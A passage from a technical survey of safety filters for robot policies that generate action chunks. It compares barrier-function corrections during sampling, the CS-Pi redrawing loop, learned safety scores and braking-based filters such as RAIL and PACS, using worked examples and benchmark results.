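where t runs down from T to 0. The relaxation ε starts at least as large as the initial violation and falls to zero. The states where h̃ is non-negative form a tube that narrows to the true safe set.

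Their main theorem covers the finite steps that a sampler really takes. At each step the software first draws the random noise and then chooses a correction such that

h̃(next) ≥ (1 − αΔt) h̃(now), with αΔt at most 1

Since h̃ starts non-negative, it stays non-negative, and at the end it equals h. The finished sample is therefore safe for every draw of noise. This works because a computer generates the noise and can account for it before choosing the correction, which is impossible with a gust of wind acting on a real robot.

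However, the algorithm enforces only a linear approximation of this condition, and Gadginmath and colleagues do not bound the accumulated error. With a relaxation that falls at a constant rate, the approximation is exact for a joint limit or a flat wall. For the distance to a convex obstacle, such as a post, it is conservative, because the distance function never lies below its tangents. It can miss a violation when the constraint function curves the other way, as it does when the path must stay inside a round region.

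A second theorem is meant to limit how far the corrections shift the policy's distribution:

KL(safe‖original) ≤ ½ · average of Σ ‖u‖²Δt / g²

where g is the noise level. The formula suggests correcting early, when g is large. But it does not hold for the method as described, because the proof treats each corrected step as a normal distribution shifted by a fixed amount, while the actual correction depends on the noise. Consider a single step with αΔt = 1 and a flat boundary. The correction moves every unsafe draw to the boundary, as projection does, so the divergence is infinite while the right side of the formula is finite.

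In experiments on simulated physics, images, and Push-T action chunks, every finished sample satisfied its constraints. Solving the quadratic program took about 33 milliseconds per step in the image tests and increased sampling time by about 13%.

### When to intervene

These papers disagree about when corrections do the least damage. Gadginmath and colleagues argue for correcting early, before the sample has settled on any details. Huang and colleagues argue that early corrections push a sample that is still mostly noise away from what the model has learned. In their maze tests, starting corrections later improved the reward and increased model mismatch only slightly. DPCC, which makes corrections from the beginning, reached a reward of 0.61 on the hopper, compared with 0.93 for SAD-Flower, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

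In image tests, Gadginmath and colleagues compared schedules that tighten the tube mostly early with schedules that tighten it mostly late. Image quality outside the constrained region was practically the same, so the tests do not settle whether early corrections are better, although tightening early reduced the largest approximation error from 22.7 to 5.8.

For robot paths, the evidence so far favours waiting to correct the sample until it has a recognisable route. The averaging problem is another reason to wait, since an early estimate may not correspond to any route. But if the chosen route is blocked, the sample may by then be too close to one mode to switch to another, and the correction then leaves it at the obstacle's edge, as projection would. The next section covers the results of Bhattacharya and colleagues, who tested several of these samplers side by side.

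### A safe sample is not a safe motion

The theorems for SafeDiffuser, SafeFlowMatcher, SAD-Flower and constricting barriers apply to the finished sample. When the constraint is on waypoints, as it usually is, they guarantee that h(xₖ) ≥ 0 for every waypoint k, but not that the robot stays safe between waypoints.

Suppose two consecutive waypoints are 0.10 m apart on opposite sides of a post with a radius of 0.03 m, each 0.05 m from its centre. Both waypoints are safe because they are 0.02 m clear of the surface, but the straight segment between them goes through the middle of the post.

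The discrete-time barrier condition also accepts this step, because the clearance is 0.02 m at both ends and so has not decreased. A dynamics model does not rule the step out either, since a robot moving at 1 m/s covers 0.10 m in 0.1 s. Trapped waypoints make the problem worse because they produce long jumps next to obstacles. A benchmark that checks only the waypoints would count such a path as safe.

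One solution is to keep waypoints further from the post. If neighbouring waypoints are at most L apart and the post has radius r, the whole segment stays clear of the post as long as every waypoint is at least

R = √(r² + (L/2)²)

from its centre. For L = 0.10 m and r = 0.03 m, R is 0.058 m, so the waypoints need an extra margin of 28 mm. The sampler must also enforce the limit on spacing, which is a constraint on pairs of waypoints. SafeDiffuser and SafeFlowMatcher check each waypoint separately. Another solution is to define the barrier function as the distance from the post to the whole segment, which again ties neighbouring waypoints together.

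The motion can be unsafe even if the planned segment is safe, because the robot may not follow the path exactly and an obstacle may move after the policy has computed the chunk. Xiao and colleagues leave safety between waypoints to a lower-level controller with its own barrier functions. In *MA-SafeDiffuser*, Ravish, Kushwaha and colleagues (2026) extend SafeDiffuser to several robots and call a separate filter during execution essential for keeping the applied commands safe.

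### Bringing the robot's motion into the sampler

*D-SafeMPC* (Sayar, Daş and colleagues, 2026) combines gradient guidance with model predictive control (MPC), which plans ahead under explicit constraints, like the predictive filters described earlier. At each denoising step, guidance first pushes the path away from obstacles and towards the goal. MPC then replaces it with a nearby path that obeys the robot's dynamics and the safety constraints, and the next denoising step starts from this corrected path. The method replans after every command.

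MPC enforces the hard constraints, so safety depends on it finding a solution in the available time. It may fail to do so if it starts from a poor path, so guidance is useful even though it guarantees nothing. The method was safer and more successful than earlier planners in four simulated scenarios with a Franka robot arm, three of them with moving obstacles. Sayar and colleagues also ran it on a real arm. Its barrier condition applies only at the sampling instants, so motion between them still needs a margin.

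Streaming flow planning removes the separate denoising process. *Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics* (Jang, Ancha and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to output the velocity of the robot's state, given the start and the goal, so each sampling step corresponds to one step of real time. The network predicts the next state, a simple controller computes a command to reach it, and a barrier filter corrects that command before the robot executes it.

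This also reduces computation. A planner that refines H waypoints over K denoising steps, and filters every waypoint at each step, solves H × K small optimisation problems per path. With 50 waypoints and 10 denoising steps, it solves 500, while the streaming planner solves 50, one for each step the robot takes. Jang and colleagues report shorter delays and better safety than existing methods in navigation, racing and locomotion, with competitive success at reaching the goal.

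Jang and colleagues' theorem covers the states the robot reaches as well as the numbers in a sample. It assumes that the robot follows a discretised dynamics model and that the filter finds a permitted command at every step, but they do not prove that such a command always exists. The theorem covers only the ends of the steps, though short steps keep the unchecked gaps small. At 1 m/s with a step of 0.01 s, the robot moves 10 mm between checks, and the extra margin around the post falls from 28 mm to 0.4 mm.

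The streaming planner loses some of the advantages of filtering during sampling. Its filter corrects one command at a time, so the network cannot adjust a whole chunk to the correction before execution, and the robot can come to a standstill, as with any barrier filter. The planner also needs its own training, so a designer cannot simply add it to an existing VLA model.

### Correcting a VLA model's chunk as it forms

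*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) applies corrections during sampling to π0.5 without retraining it. The model generates a chunk of ten future actions in ten flow steps. After each flow step, the software adds up the commanded velocities to predict the gripper's path. It then checks the discrete-time barrier condition between consecutive points on the path, using the gripper's clearance minus a safety margin as the barrier function. If any pair of points fails, the software finds the smallest change to the chunk's movement commands that satisfies the condition for all ten actions. The next flow step starts from the corrected chunk. The robot can therefore begin a detour several actions before a potential collision, whereas a filter that checks one action at a time may need a large correction at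 the last moment. Each correction involves 30 variables and takes less than a millisecond.

On SafeLIBERO, the method avoided collisions in 82.8% of episodes and completed the task in 81.6%, compared with 77.9% and 68.1% for VLSA. The largest gains were on the long tasks. Better information about the obstacles may explain part of the improvement. English and colleagues took the obstacles' positions from the simulator, while the VLSA figures match those that Hu and colleagues published for a filter that located obstacles with cameras.

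The robot still collided in 17.2% of episodes, even when given the obstacles' true positions. The constraint covers only the end effector at the predicted points and represents every obstacle as a sphere.

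## Redrawing actions until one is safe and likely under the policy

CS-Pi, from Bhattacharya and colleagues, checks a chunk after the policy has finished generating it, whereas the samplers described so far correct the chunk during generation. If the chunk is unsafe, CS-Pi projects it onto the safe set and uses the result only as a starting point for another draw. The robot therefore usually executes a chunk that the policy itself generated.

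### The loop

CS-Pi works with an unmodified flow policy and needs only a way to find the nearest safe chunk.

1. Draw a chunk a from the policy in the usual way.
2. Find the nearest safe chunk c and the distance d between a and c.
3. If d is zero, or below a small tolerance, execute a.
4. Otherwise, compute n = k/(k + d), mix c with fresh Gaussian noise z to get X = nc + (1 − n)z, and run the policy's flow from time n to time 1. Call the result a and go back to step 2.

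The mixture in step 4 has the same form as the noisy chunks in flow-matching training, so the network can continue from it. For any constant k the designer chooses, a larger correction adds more noise. With k = 1, a correction of 0.1 gives n = 0.91, so the policy reruns the last 9% of its flow. A correction of 1 gives n = 0.5, so the policy reruns the last half.

Bayes' rule shows where the next draw is likely to land. Given a finished chunk a, the noisy chunk at time n has a normal distribution with mean na and standard deviation 1 − n. Working backwards from X, the density of the next draw is proportional to

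p(a) exp(−‖a − (c + σz)‖² / 2σ²), with σ = (1 − n)/n = d/k

where p is the policy's density. The loop therefore samples from the policy through a window of width σ, centred near the projection. In the example, the small correction gives a window of width 0.1 and the large one a window of width 1. If the window is centred on c and another route lies two units away, that route keeps 14% of its density in the wide window and practically none in the narrow one. A large correction thus gives the policy a chance to change routes, while a small one keeps it close to the original plan. The formula is exact only if the rerun samples at random from all the chunks that could have produced X. In the tests the rerun is deterministic, so the formula is only a guide.

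The method approaches rejection as k goes to 0 and projection as k grows. For a correction of 1, k = 0.01 gives n = 0.01, and the rerun is almost a fresh draw from pure noise. With k = 100, n is 0.99 and the rerun returns almost exactly the projection.

### Changing routes

To test whether the loop changes routes, Bhattacharya and colleagues trained a small flow policy with two equally likely modes and blocked one of them. Of 500 draws, 241 landed in the blocked mode. CS-Pi moved 86% of these to the open mode, compared with 93% for exact rejection. Projection, SafeDiffuser and SafeFlowMatcher at its published settings moved none. They returned actions near the blocked mode that were safe but that the policy would rarely have sampled. CS-Pi needed about as many network calls as rejection here because about half of all fresh draws were safe.

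In harder tasks, the best settings were closer to projection. On the shelf task described below, k was 50 and the first correction averaged 0.29, so n was already 0.994, and the loop mostly made small repairs to the projected chunk. With k = 1, the loop added much more noise, the corrections hardly shrank from one pass to the next, and safe success fell to 66.7%.

### How the samplers compare

Bhattacharya and colleagues ran CS-Pi and seven alternatives on the same policies, each with the best settings they found. Trust Sampling is gradient guidance that limits how far it follows the gradient at each noise level. The table gives safe success rates in percent.

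| | 2D navigation | Shelf | 10 spheres | 16 spheres | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 5.2 | 3.3 | 8.9 | 0.8 | 10 |
| Gradient guidance | 67.2 | 32.0 | 23.6 | 4.7 | 25 |
| Trust Sampling | 34.9 | 53.3 | 77.0 | 38.7 | 20 |
| Rejection | 79.4 | 34.7 | 56.7 | 14.1 | – |
| Projection | 99.8 | 55.3 | 88.2 | 62.1 | 40 |
| SafeDiffuser | 100.0 | 13.3 | 36.4 | 7.4 | – |
| SafeFlowMatcher | 45.2 | 44.7 | 61.8 | 21.9 | – |
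| CS-Pi | 99.0 | 81.3 | 99.9 | 91.8 | 55 |

In the shelf test, a simulated arm had to move a small cube from a shelf to a table in 150 tasks, with obstacles that were not in the demonstrations. CS-Pi did better than projection mainly because it reached the cube more often, in 84.7% of tasks compared with 58.7%. Their collision rates differed less, at 3.3% for CS-Pi and 6.0% for projection. Projection and gradient guidance moved the arm away from the obstacles, but often also away from the cube. Gradient guidance failed two-thirds of the tasks, although it collided in only 0.7%.

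The 81.3% is probably a little high. Four repeat evaluations at the same k averaged 75.8%, still about 20 points above projection. Unlike the other methods, CS-Pi also had the advantage of projecting its last draw if the loop ran out of passes. Without this final step, it scored 74.0% on the shelf. The step matters more in the test where an arm moves among 16 spheres. There, 47% of runs ended in a final projection, and without it safe success fell from 91.8% to 69.9%, not far above the 62.1% for projection alone.

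The ranking is different in two dimensions. SafeDiffuser, projection and CS-Pi all reached at least 99%, and only SafeDiffuser had no failures. CS-Pi kept 86% of paths entirely within the area covered by the demonstrations, compared with 83% for SafeDiffuser and 64% for projection. CS-Pi's actions were slightly more likely under the policy, but SafeDiffuser made only a third as many network calls. A designer with a simple planar task therefore has little reason to choose the newer CS-Pi over SafeDiffuser. On the shelf tasks, however, SafeDiffuser safely completed only 13.3%.

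In the real-robot test, a Franka arm running π0.5 had to pick up an apple and put it on a plate, with 20 trials per method over two layouts. CS-Pi succeeded safely in 11 trials, projection in 8 and the policy alone in 2. CS-Pi's improvement over the policy alone is unlikely to be chance, but its three-trial lead over projection could easily be chance, since two equally good methods would differ by at least that much about half the time.

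The extra draws add little network time. In the shelf runs, CS-Pi made 271 network calls per run, compared with 240 for the policy alone and 8,745 for rejection. Finding the nearest safe chunk took far longer. A shelf run took 4.6 seconds of computing with the policy alone, 49 with projection and 76 with CS-Pi. On the real arm, where the projection was faster, each step took 0.143 seconds with CS-Pi and 0.099 with projection.

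The loop can also handle preferences, such as keeping the gripper upright, by replacing the projection with a step that balances the preference against staying close to the current draw. In a simulated reaching task, this method met both the position and orientation targets in 65.6% of runs, compared with at most 6.7% for guidance. But its peak joint accelerations were about 14 times those of the unfiltered policy.

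### When the redraws run out

Any method that redraws needs a limit B on the number of draws. If each independent draw has probability Z of being safe, all B draws are unsafe with probability (1 − Z)^B. For Z = 1% and B = 100 this is 37%, and reducing it to 1% would take 459 draws. Rejection collided in 38.7% of the shelf tasks even with a budget of 100 redraws.

Each CS-Pi redraw starts from the previous projection, so the redraws are not independent. They usually get closer to the safe set, but Bhattacharya and colleagues do not prove that the loop converges. On the real arm, the median correction shrank to 20% of its previous size after the first redraw, but only to 77% after the fourth. In the 2D layout with the narrowest gap, it fell from 4.1 to 2.9 and then stalled. A stall can mean that the policy gives almost no probability to safe chunks, in which case no sampler can return one that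 is both safe and likely. The software can detect the stall and stop early, but the robot still needs an action to execute.

If no redraw is safe, CS-Pi projects the last draw. The projection alone guarantees a safe chunk, provided that one exists and the projection is exact. On the real arm, the policy's first draw was safe for 74% of the 1,879 chunks, and the loop found a safe redraw for another 21%. The remaining 5% ended in a projection, which happened at least once in 15 of the 20 trials. These projections were not exact, and half of the projected chunks still overlapped the forbidden region by 9.7 mm or more. A designer who needs a guarantee would have to check the projected chunk again and keep another fallback ready, such as a verified stop.

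Even an exact projection ensures only that the planned chunk is safe. The controller left the arm about 50 mm short of its commanded positions, so the arm could still hit an obstacle while executing a collision-free plan. The software also estimated the obstacles only once per trial, from a single depth camera, and nothing in the scene moved. If an obstacle had moved during a trial, the safe set would have been wrong for every later chunk.

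CS-Pi also looks only one chunk ahead, so it can enter a dead end, like the left-hand corridor in the earlier example. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* tested its approximate score in six simulated household settings, comparing alternatives only when an alarm flagged the policy's action. This reduced the average safety cost by 1.9% to 57.5%, with task success within 2.5 points of the policy's own. However, this method misses dead ends that trigger no alarm.

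### Picking the safest of several candidates

A simpler option is to draw several candidates at once and let a learned score choose among them. *EigenSafe* derives such a score from the probability that a robot stays safe for t more steps after taking action u in state x. For a fixed policy and large t, this probability is approximately

κ ψ(x, u) γ^t

Here κ is a constant, and γ, which is the same for every starting state, is the factor by which the probability falls at each step. Only the score ψ differs between actions. If one candidate scores 0.8 and another 0.4, the first is twice as likely to remain safe over a long horizon. A network learns ψ and γ from recorded transitions. Training makes γ times the current score match the score at the next step, which counts as zero after a failure, and keeps the largest score close to 1.

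In the test, a real arm had to pick up a bowl of almonds and pour them into a pan without spilling any or hitting anything. The training data contained recordings of 150 successes and 203 failures, with at least 50 of each of four kinds of failure, such as dropping almonds on the way. At every step the policy proposed 50 actions. Choosing actions with higher scores generally made the robot both safer and more successful, but choosing the top-ranked action did not. The tenth-ranked action gave the best results and also beat a policy trained only on the successful recordings. The researchers attribute the exception for the top-ranked action to actions unlike those in the data, for which the network's scores are unreliable. The highest of 50 imperfect scores tends to be an overestimate. Each setting had only 20 trials.

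The score ranks candidates but does not guarantee that any of them is safe, since one always ranks first even if all 50 lead to a spill. The theorems apply to the exact ψ and do not bound the network's error. They also assume, among other things, that random motion can eventually take the robot from any safe state to any part of the safe set. Finally, the score describes the behaviour in the recordings, and choosing among candidates makes the robot behave differently.

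*Detecting Is Not Choosing* suggests that learned scores may be better at identifying dangerous states than at identifying safe actions within them. It trained safety scores on chunks from π0.5 and measured how often an unsafe case received a higher predicted risk than a safe one, where guessing gives 50%. Across different states, the scores reached 78% to 86%, but a score given only the state, without the proposed chunk, also reached 86%. Among 16 candidates in the same state, the scores given the chunks reached only 55% to 56%. The training data may have been insufficient, as only 1,641 of 46,202 decisions offered both safe and unsafe candidates. *EigenSafe* used data from one task with more failures than successes, which may explain its better result.

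*DiVeR* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar shortage by giving more weight in training to states where the candidates differ most. Its score raised the task success of π0 and π0.5 by up to 13.6%. That score predicts success, however, and nobody has yet shown that the same weighting improves a safety score.

Even a perfect score can't pick a safe action if every candidate is unsafe. In that case, the simulator-based filter in *Detecting Is Not Choosing* can try two short lifting motions. On LIBERO-10, the filter raised the share of episodes without a violation from 70.5% to 94.0%, while task success fell from 88% to 83%. When the policy's first chunk was unsafe, none of 64 candidates was safe in 43% to 44% of cases. If every draw had even a 5% chance of being safe, all 64 would fail only 4% of the time, so in many of these states the policy almost never generates a safe chunk.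 For this policy, having a good fallback improved safety more than having many samples to choose from. Trying the lifting motions whenever the first chunk was unsafe, without ranking any other candidates, came within 0.8 points of the full method's safety on LIBERO's Spatial suite and 3.5 points on LIBERO-10.

A learned score can also be combined with a separate check. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) ranks candidates by predicted risk, then passes them through a model-based filter before the robot moves. If the filter is sound, a poor ranking can waste time or make the robot fail its task, but it cannot make the robot execute an unsafe chunk.

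## Stopping along the planned path

A robot arm at rest can't hit anyone, although a person can still walk into it. A filter can therefore keep people safe by checking, before each short motion, that the arm will still have time to stop afterwards. The filter needs only a failsafe plan, a motion already verified to bring the robot to a safe state (for an arm, usually a stop). It doesn't have to find a way round an obstacle or wait for the policy to produce a safe sample.

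### Keeping a verified stop in reserve

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, describe the method for an arm with a learned controller. The controller might choose a new goal five times a second, while the filter repeats these steps 250 times a second:

1. While the robot executes the current step, the software plans the next step towards the goal and adds a full braking manoeuvre to the end of it.
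2. It checks whether anyone could touch the arm between the start of this plan and the moment the arm comes to rest.
3. If nobody could, the robot executes the new step, and the software stores the braking manoeuvre that follows it.
4. Otherwise, the robot starts the braking manoeuvre stored in the previous round.

The safety proof is by induction. The robot starts at rest, so it is initially safe. Suppose that at the start of some later step it has a verified stop ready. If the new plan passes the check, the next step is safe and ends with another verified stop ready. If the plan fails, the robot executes the stop it already has. Either way, it always has a verified stop, so it stays safe indefinitely. The stored stop remains valid even if the person moves, because the check allowed for every movement the person could make before the arm came to rest.

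The software keeps planning while the arm brakes, and the robot speeds up again as soon as a new plan passes the safety check. A late or absurd policy output does no harm because the robot always has a plan that brings it to a stop. A filter without a stored stopping plan, such as Agarwal's barrier filter, has no verified fallback when its quadratic program has no solution.

The argument is the same as for Wabersich and Zeilinger's predictive filter, with all positions at rest as the terminal safe set. The difference is that Thumm and Althoff do not search for a way to reach that set. Their robot brakes along the path it was already following. Let s measure progress along the path, and let q(s) be the joint angles at that point. The joint velocity is then

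q′(s) ṡ

where ṡ is 1 at the planned speed. The filter lowers ṡ, to zero if necessary, and leaves q(s) alone. The arm passes through the same positions in the same order, only more slowly. In normal motion the planner keeps accelerations low to protect the joints, but for braking it uses the manufacturer's physical limits, which shortens the stop.

### How far a hand can get before the arm stops

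The check needs to cover every position a person could occupy while the arm is still moving. Schepp, Thumm and colleagues, in *SaRA*, compute these positions as reachable sets. Suppose a sensor locates a person's wrist with an error of at most δ, and no body part moves faster than v. After time t, the wrist is somewhere in a ball around the measured position with radius

δ + vt

The software also computes a ball from limits on acceleration. If the sensor measures the wrist's velocity with an error of at most η, and the wrist accelerates at no more than a, the centre of the ball moves with the measured velocity and its radius is

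δ + ηt + ½at²

For a hand at rest, under Schepp and colleagues' limits (2 m/s and 50 m/s²), the acceleration ball is smaller than the speed ball for about the first 0.08 seconds and larger after that. Another set is based on the length of the person's outstretched limbs. A motion is safe if, in every short interval until the robot arm stops, at least one of these sets stays clear of the arm.

The relevant time is the sensor delay plus the braking time. In the experiments of Schepp and colleagues, the delay was 10 milliseconds, the position error was at most 4 mm, and the hand had a radius of 0.205 m around the wrist. Using the speed limit, the hand could be anywhere within the following distances of the measured wrist position:

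| State of the arm | Braking time | Region the hand could reach |
|---|---|---|
| At rest | 0 s | 0.23 m |
| Average in the experiments | 0.187 s | 0.60 m |
| Longest in the experiments | 0.528 s | 1.29 m |

Braking time matters far more than sensor error, because every extra tenth of a second adds 20 cm to the distance the arm must keep from people. A slow arm stops sooner, so it can work closer to them. A filter of this kind often slows the arm instead of stopping it, because after a few steps of braking the arm needs less time to stop and the next plan may pass.

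Schepp and colleagues speed up the check by representing body parts and robot links as capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends. Two capsules overlap only if the distance between their central line segments is at most the sum of their radii. Computing all the human sets and comparing them with the arm took less than 0.1 milliseconds, while standard robot controllers send a command every 0.5 to 4 milliseconds. In tests, a person punched towards the gripper and aimed a headbutt at the arm, and the arm always stopped in time.

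The check also needs a margin for the robot, because a real arm never follows its plan exactly. Thumm and Althoff assumed perfect tracking. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes a bounded tracking error and enlarges the space the arm could occupy to match. It also assumes that people approach at no more than 1.6 m/s, whereas the earlier paper used 2 m/s and cited the same standard. Over the average braking time, the lower speed reduces the distance a person could cover by 8 cm.

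### RAIL: a separate planner for the stop

Jung, Anthony and colleagues (2024), in *RAIL*, added a failsafe filter to diffusion policies and measured how it affected their success. The policy proposes 32 actions, and the robot executes the first 8 or 16 before querying it again. The filter checks those 8 or 16 actions for collisions, then uses a separate backup planner to find a stopping motion that begins where they end. If either step fails, the robot executes the last verified stop. The backup planner describes each stop with a few numbers, such as one per joint, and an optimiser chooses them to avoid collisions. The stop can leave the planned path, unlike the braking in Thumm and Althoff's method.

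An action chunk lists separate positions, but an arm can also hit something between them, as in the earlier example of two safe waypoints on opposite sides of a post. Jung and colleagues therefore check the whole volume that the arm sweeps through. They divide the motion into slices of length δ. During a slice, a joint at angle q with speed q̇ stays between

q − δ|q̇| − ½āδ² and q + δ|q̇| + ½āδ²

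where ā is the joint's largest acceleration. As the joint turns through this range, the point (cos q, sin q) traces a short arc, and the software encloses the arc in a rectangle. Combining the rectangles joint by joint gives a volume that contains every link throughout the slice.

Short time slices keep this volume close to the real one. Suppose a joint turns at 1 rad/s with ā = 10 rad/s², and a slice lasts 0.01 seconds. The joint moves by at most 0.0105 radians, which shifts a point 0.8 m away by about 8 mm, and the rectangle adds almost nothing to the volume. If the joint turned by 60 degrees within one slice, the rectangle would be about 11 cm thick at the same distance. The value of ā is a weak point in the proof. Jung and colleagues take it from the demonstrations and add a small margin, but a filtered robot may stop and restart in ways that no demonstrator did, so its acceleration could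 exceed ā.

The filter also assumes full observability, meaning that it receives the true state of the robot, the positions of all relevant objects and their physical properties. Because it plans the next piece while the robot is still executing the current one, it must also predict what the policy will observe when that piece ends. This prediction is feasible for a policy that takes in a list of object positions, but Jung and colleagues call it a potential bottleneck for policies that use camera images or language, including VLA models.

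They tested the filter in two mazes and in a task where a simulated arm picks a can out of clutter and places it in a bin. ACT is another imitation-learning policy that outputs action chunks. The collision figures are shares of all state transitions, not of episodes.

| | Task success | Collisions | Safe success | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze: diffusion policy | 100% | 5.7% | 15% | 470 |
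| Large maze: diffusion policy with RAIL | 95% | 0% | 95% | 532 |
| Can: diffusion policy | 78% | 27.2% | 58% | 723 |
| Can: diffusion policy with RAIL | 68% | 0% | 68% | 1,385 |
| Can: ACT | 74% | 35.4% | 62% | 1,435 |
| Can: ACT with RAIL | 58% | 0% | 58% | 1,294 |

The filter removed all collisions, which had made up 5% to 35% of transitions across the tests. In the large maze, the backup planner alone reached the goal in only 49% of episodes because it cannot plan far ahead. In the combined system, the policy found the route and the filter kept the robot off the walls. Gradient guidance with a learned safety classifier helped much less, raising the rate of safe success from 15% to 18%. But the maze test makes the filter look more effective than it otherwise would, because Jung and colleagues deliberately trained the policy on data that included collisions.

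Both policies succeeded less often in the can task under the filter. They had learned to push the clutter aside, so some of their successes depended on collisions that the filter prevented. The diffusion policy's safe success rate still rose by ten points, while ACT's fell by four.

Jung and colleagues also compared eight trained versions of each policy with and without the filter. When diffusion policies executed 8 actions per query, the filter raised safe success for every version, by 9.25 points on average. With 16 actions, the average gain was 2.25 points, and results ranged from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 10. ACT gained 2 points on average with 8 actions and lost 7.2 with 16. The *RAIL* project page gives only the two averages for 8 actions. Executing fewer actions per query probably helped because the filter has less motion to verify at once and the policy gets twice as many chances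 to propose a different plan.

The versions that gained most from filtering typically did not have the highest success before it. Jung and colleagues suggest that weaker versions may have conflicted with the filter less often, and that being forced to move cautiously helps in tight spaces. In one episode, the diffusion policy proposed one unsafe plan after another until a safe one passed. The filter then works like rejection sampling, with the robot waiting safely between draws. This takes time, and episodes with the filtered diffusion policy lasted almost twice as long.

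On a real Franka arm, the filtered policy completed a pick-and-place task among wine glasses and stacked blocks, but Jung and colleagues give no success rate. Each plan took 0.42 seconds, and a hand moving at 2 m/s could travel 84 cm in that time. The filter therefore suits scenes where nothing else moves, which they assumed in this test.

### PACS: braking through the whole chunk

PACS (path-consistent safety filter), by Römer and colleagues, is a stopping filter for scenes with moving people. It combines Thumm and Althoff's braking method with action chunks. Earlier filters of this type accept a single goal position, where the arm comes to rest. If they were given a chunk of many small actions, the arm would either stop after every action or skip some and lose precision.

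PACS adds up the joint movements in the chunk to get a list of waypoints. It then computes the fastest smooth motion through them within limits on joint speed, acceleration and jerk, which is the rate of change of acceleration. This takes about 5 milliseconds per chunk. Every millisecond after that, the filter checks the next small step together with a braking manoeuvre along the same path. The robot executes the step if it passes the check, and otherwise executes the last verified stop. Each check takes 0.2 milliseconds.

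Braking along the planned path keeps the arm in the planned positions but changes the timing. A policy that observes the arm's speed might then receive a speed of zero halfway through a reach, which may never occur in the demonstrations. Römer and colleagues therefore recommend policies that observe only camera images and joint angles. Their simulated policy didn't quite follow this rule, because it received positions from the last two time steps and could have inferred speed from them. Its success rate did not suffer, so the rule may not matter for every task.

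### Two rules for contact

A filter that prevents all contact would rule out tasks that require a robot to touch people. PACS supports two safety rules from industrial practice. Under speed-and-separation monitoring, the robot must stop before a person could touch it. Under power-and-force limiting, the robot may touch someone while moving if its kinetic energy is below a limit for the part of the body it touches.

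Both rules are now part of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the international standard for industrial robot cells. The standard also absorbed most of an earlier specification for robots that work alongside people. It applies to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public and where the operators are working adults, so it doesn't cover a robot that feeds someone at home.

Römer and colleagues apply the no-contact rule when the robot sorts blocks beside a person. For taking a block from someone's hand, they allow 0.265 joules if the hand can move away and 0.014 if the robot could trap it. For feeding, the limit is 0.001 joules, to protect the eye. A limit of E joules corresponds to a speed of

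√(2E/m)

where m is the effective mass of the arm at the point of contact. Thumm and colleagues calculated 4.3 kg for one position of a different arm. With that mass, the three limits allow about 35, 8 and 2 cm/s.

The limits for free and trapped contact differ so much because a free hand can move when hit. Thumm and colleagues cite experiments in which the safe force was up to 20 times higher for free contact. Their filter treats every contact as one that could trap someone unless it can rule this out. It rules out trapping if the person cannot reach a table, wall or other fixed surface in the time considered, if the gap between arm and surface is wider than the body part, or if the relevant link is moving away from the surface. It makes similar checks for trapping between two robot links.

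To measure how much each rule slowed the arm, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing tasks at a table and replayed their movements beside a simulated arm. They measured how far the arm moved along its path as a percentage of how far it would have moved unfiltered in the same time. An arm that stopped whenever anyone came within 1.17 m of its base covered 7%. Stopping at the last possible moment raised this to 59%. With energy limits that treated every contact as trapping, the arm covered 82%, and separate limits for free contact raised this to 93%. On a real arm, the full method reached 94%, compared with 56% for stopping at the last moment.

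In tests where the robot hit a force sensor and a pendulum, no contact exceeded its limit. But the energy rule's calculation includes only the robot's motion, so it assumes that people don't move into the robot in a way that makes the contact worse. The no-contact rule doesn't need this assumption, because it requires the arm to be at rest before anyone can reach it.

### What braking did to task success

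Römer and colleagues tested PACS in simulation on three standard tasks: lifting a cube, moving a can and fitting a square nut onto a peg. They added a ball that moved around the table and ran 100 trials of each task. The results table gives task success.

| | Lift | Can | Square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller, no filter | 100% | 99% | 74% | 91% |
| PACS, filter switched off | 92% | 83% | 34% | 70% |
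| PACS, no-contact rule | 97% | 80% | 30% | 69% |
| PACS, energy rule | 93% | 85% | 38% | 72% |
| One action at a time, no-contact rule | 97% | 26% | 0% | 41% |
| One action at a time, energy rule | 94% | 33% | 4% | 44% |
| Barrier filter, no-contact rule | 11% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

With the same motion planner, braking had no visible effect on average success, which was 70% without the filter and 69% or 72% with it. Planning through the whole chunk raised success by 28 points compared with handling one action at a time.

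Römer and colleagues attribute the fall from 91% to 70% mostly to small errors in converting the policy's gripper positions into joint angles. Braking did not cause it, since the filter was off in both cases. The two versions also used different chunk settings, with the original controller executing eight 50-millisecond actions per query and PACS executing two 100-millisecond actions. Nevertheless, adding PACS to a policy that outputs gripper positions could lower success even if the filter never intervenes.

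On their project page, Römer and colleagues say that PACS outperforms methods such as barrier filters by "up to 68%". This is the difference in percentage points between success rates of 72% for PACS and 4% for the barrier filter, so PACS succeeded 18 times as often. However, the 72% is for the energy rule, while the barrier filter had to avoid all contact. With the no-contact rule for both, the difference is 65 points.

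The barrier filter's 4% does not show how barrier filters usually perform. The VLSA filter raised the success of π0.5 on SafeLIBERO, where the obstacles stood still and the arm often had room to go around them. In the tests of Römer and colleagues, the obstacle kept moving across the table where the robot worked. Waiting for it to pass worked well, but repeatedly steering away from it took the policy into unfamiliar states.

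The hardware tests ran a diffusion policy on a Franka arm. The handover tests also ran SmolVLA, a small VLA model that uses flow matching. Each row covers 30 trials with the filter off and 30 with it on.

| | Success, filter off | Success, PACS | Time steps in violation, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion policy | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Handover, diffusion policy | 100% | 97% | 32% |
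| Handover, SmolVLA | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 63% | 63% | 85% |
| Average | 79% | 80% | 56% |

PACS had no violations, so its safe success rate was also 80%. The filter makes its decisions with the same kind of reachable sets that define a violation. The absence of violations therefore shows that the software works as designed, but not that people always stay below the assumed speed or that the sensors never lose track of a hand. In the feeding trials, Römer and colleagues used a printed face with a hole for the mouth, and they tried the task with a real person only as a demonstration.

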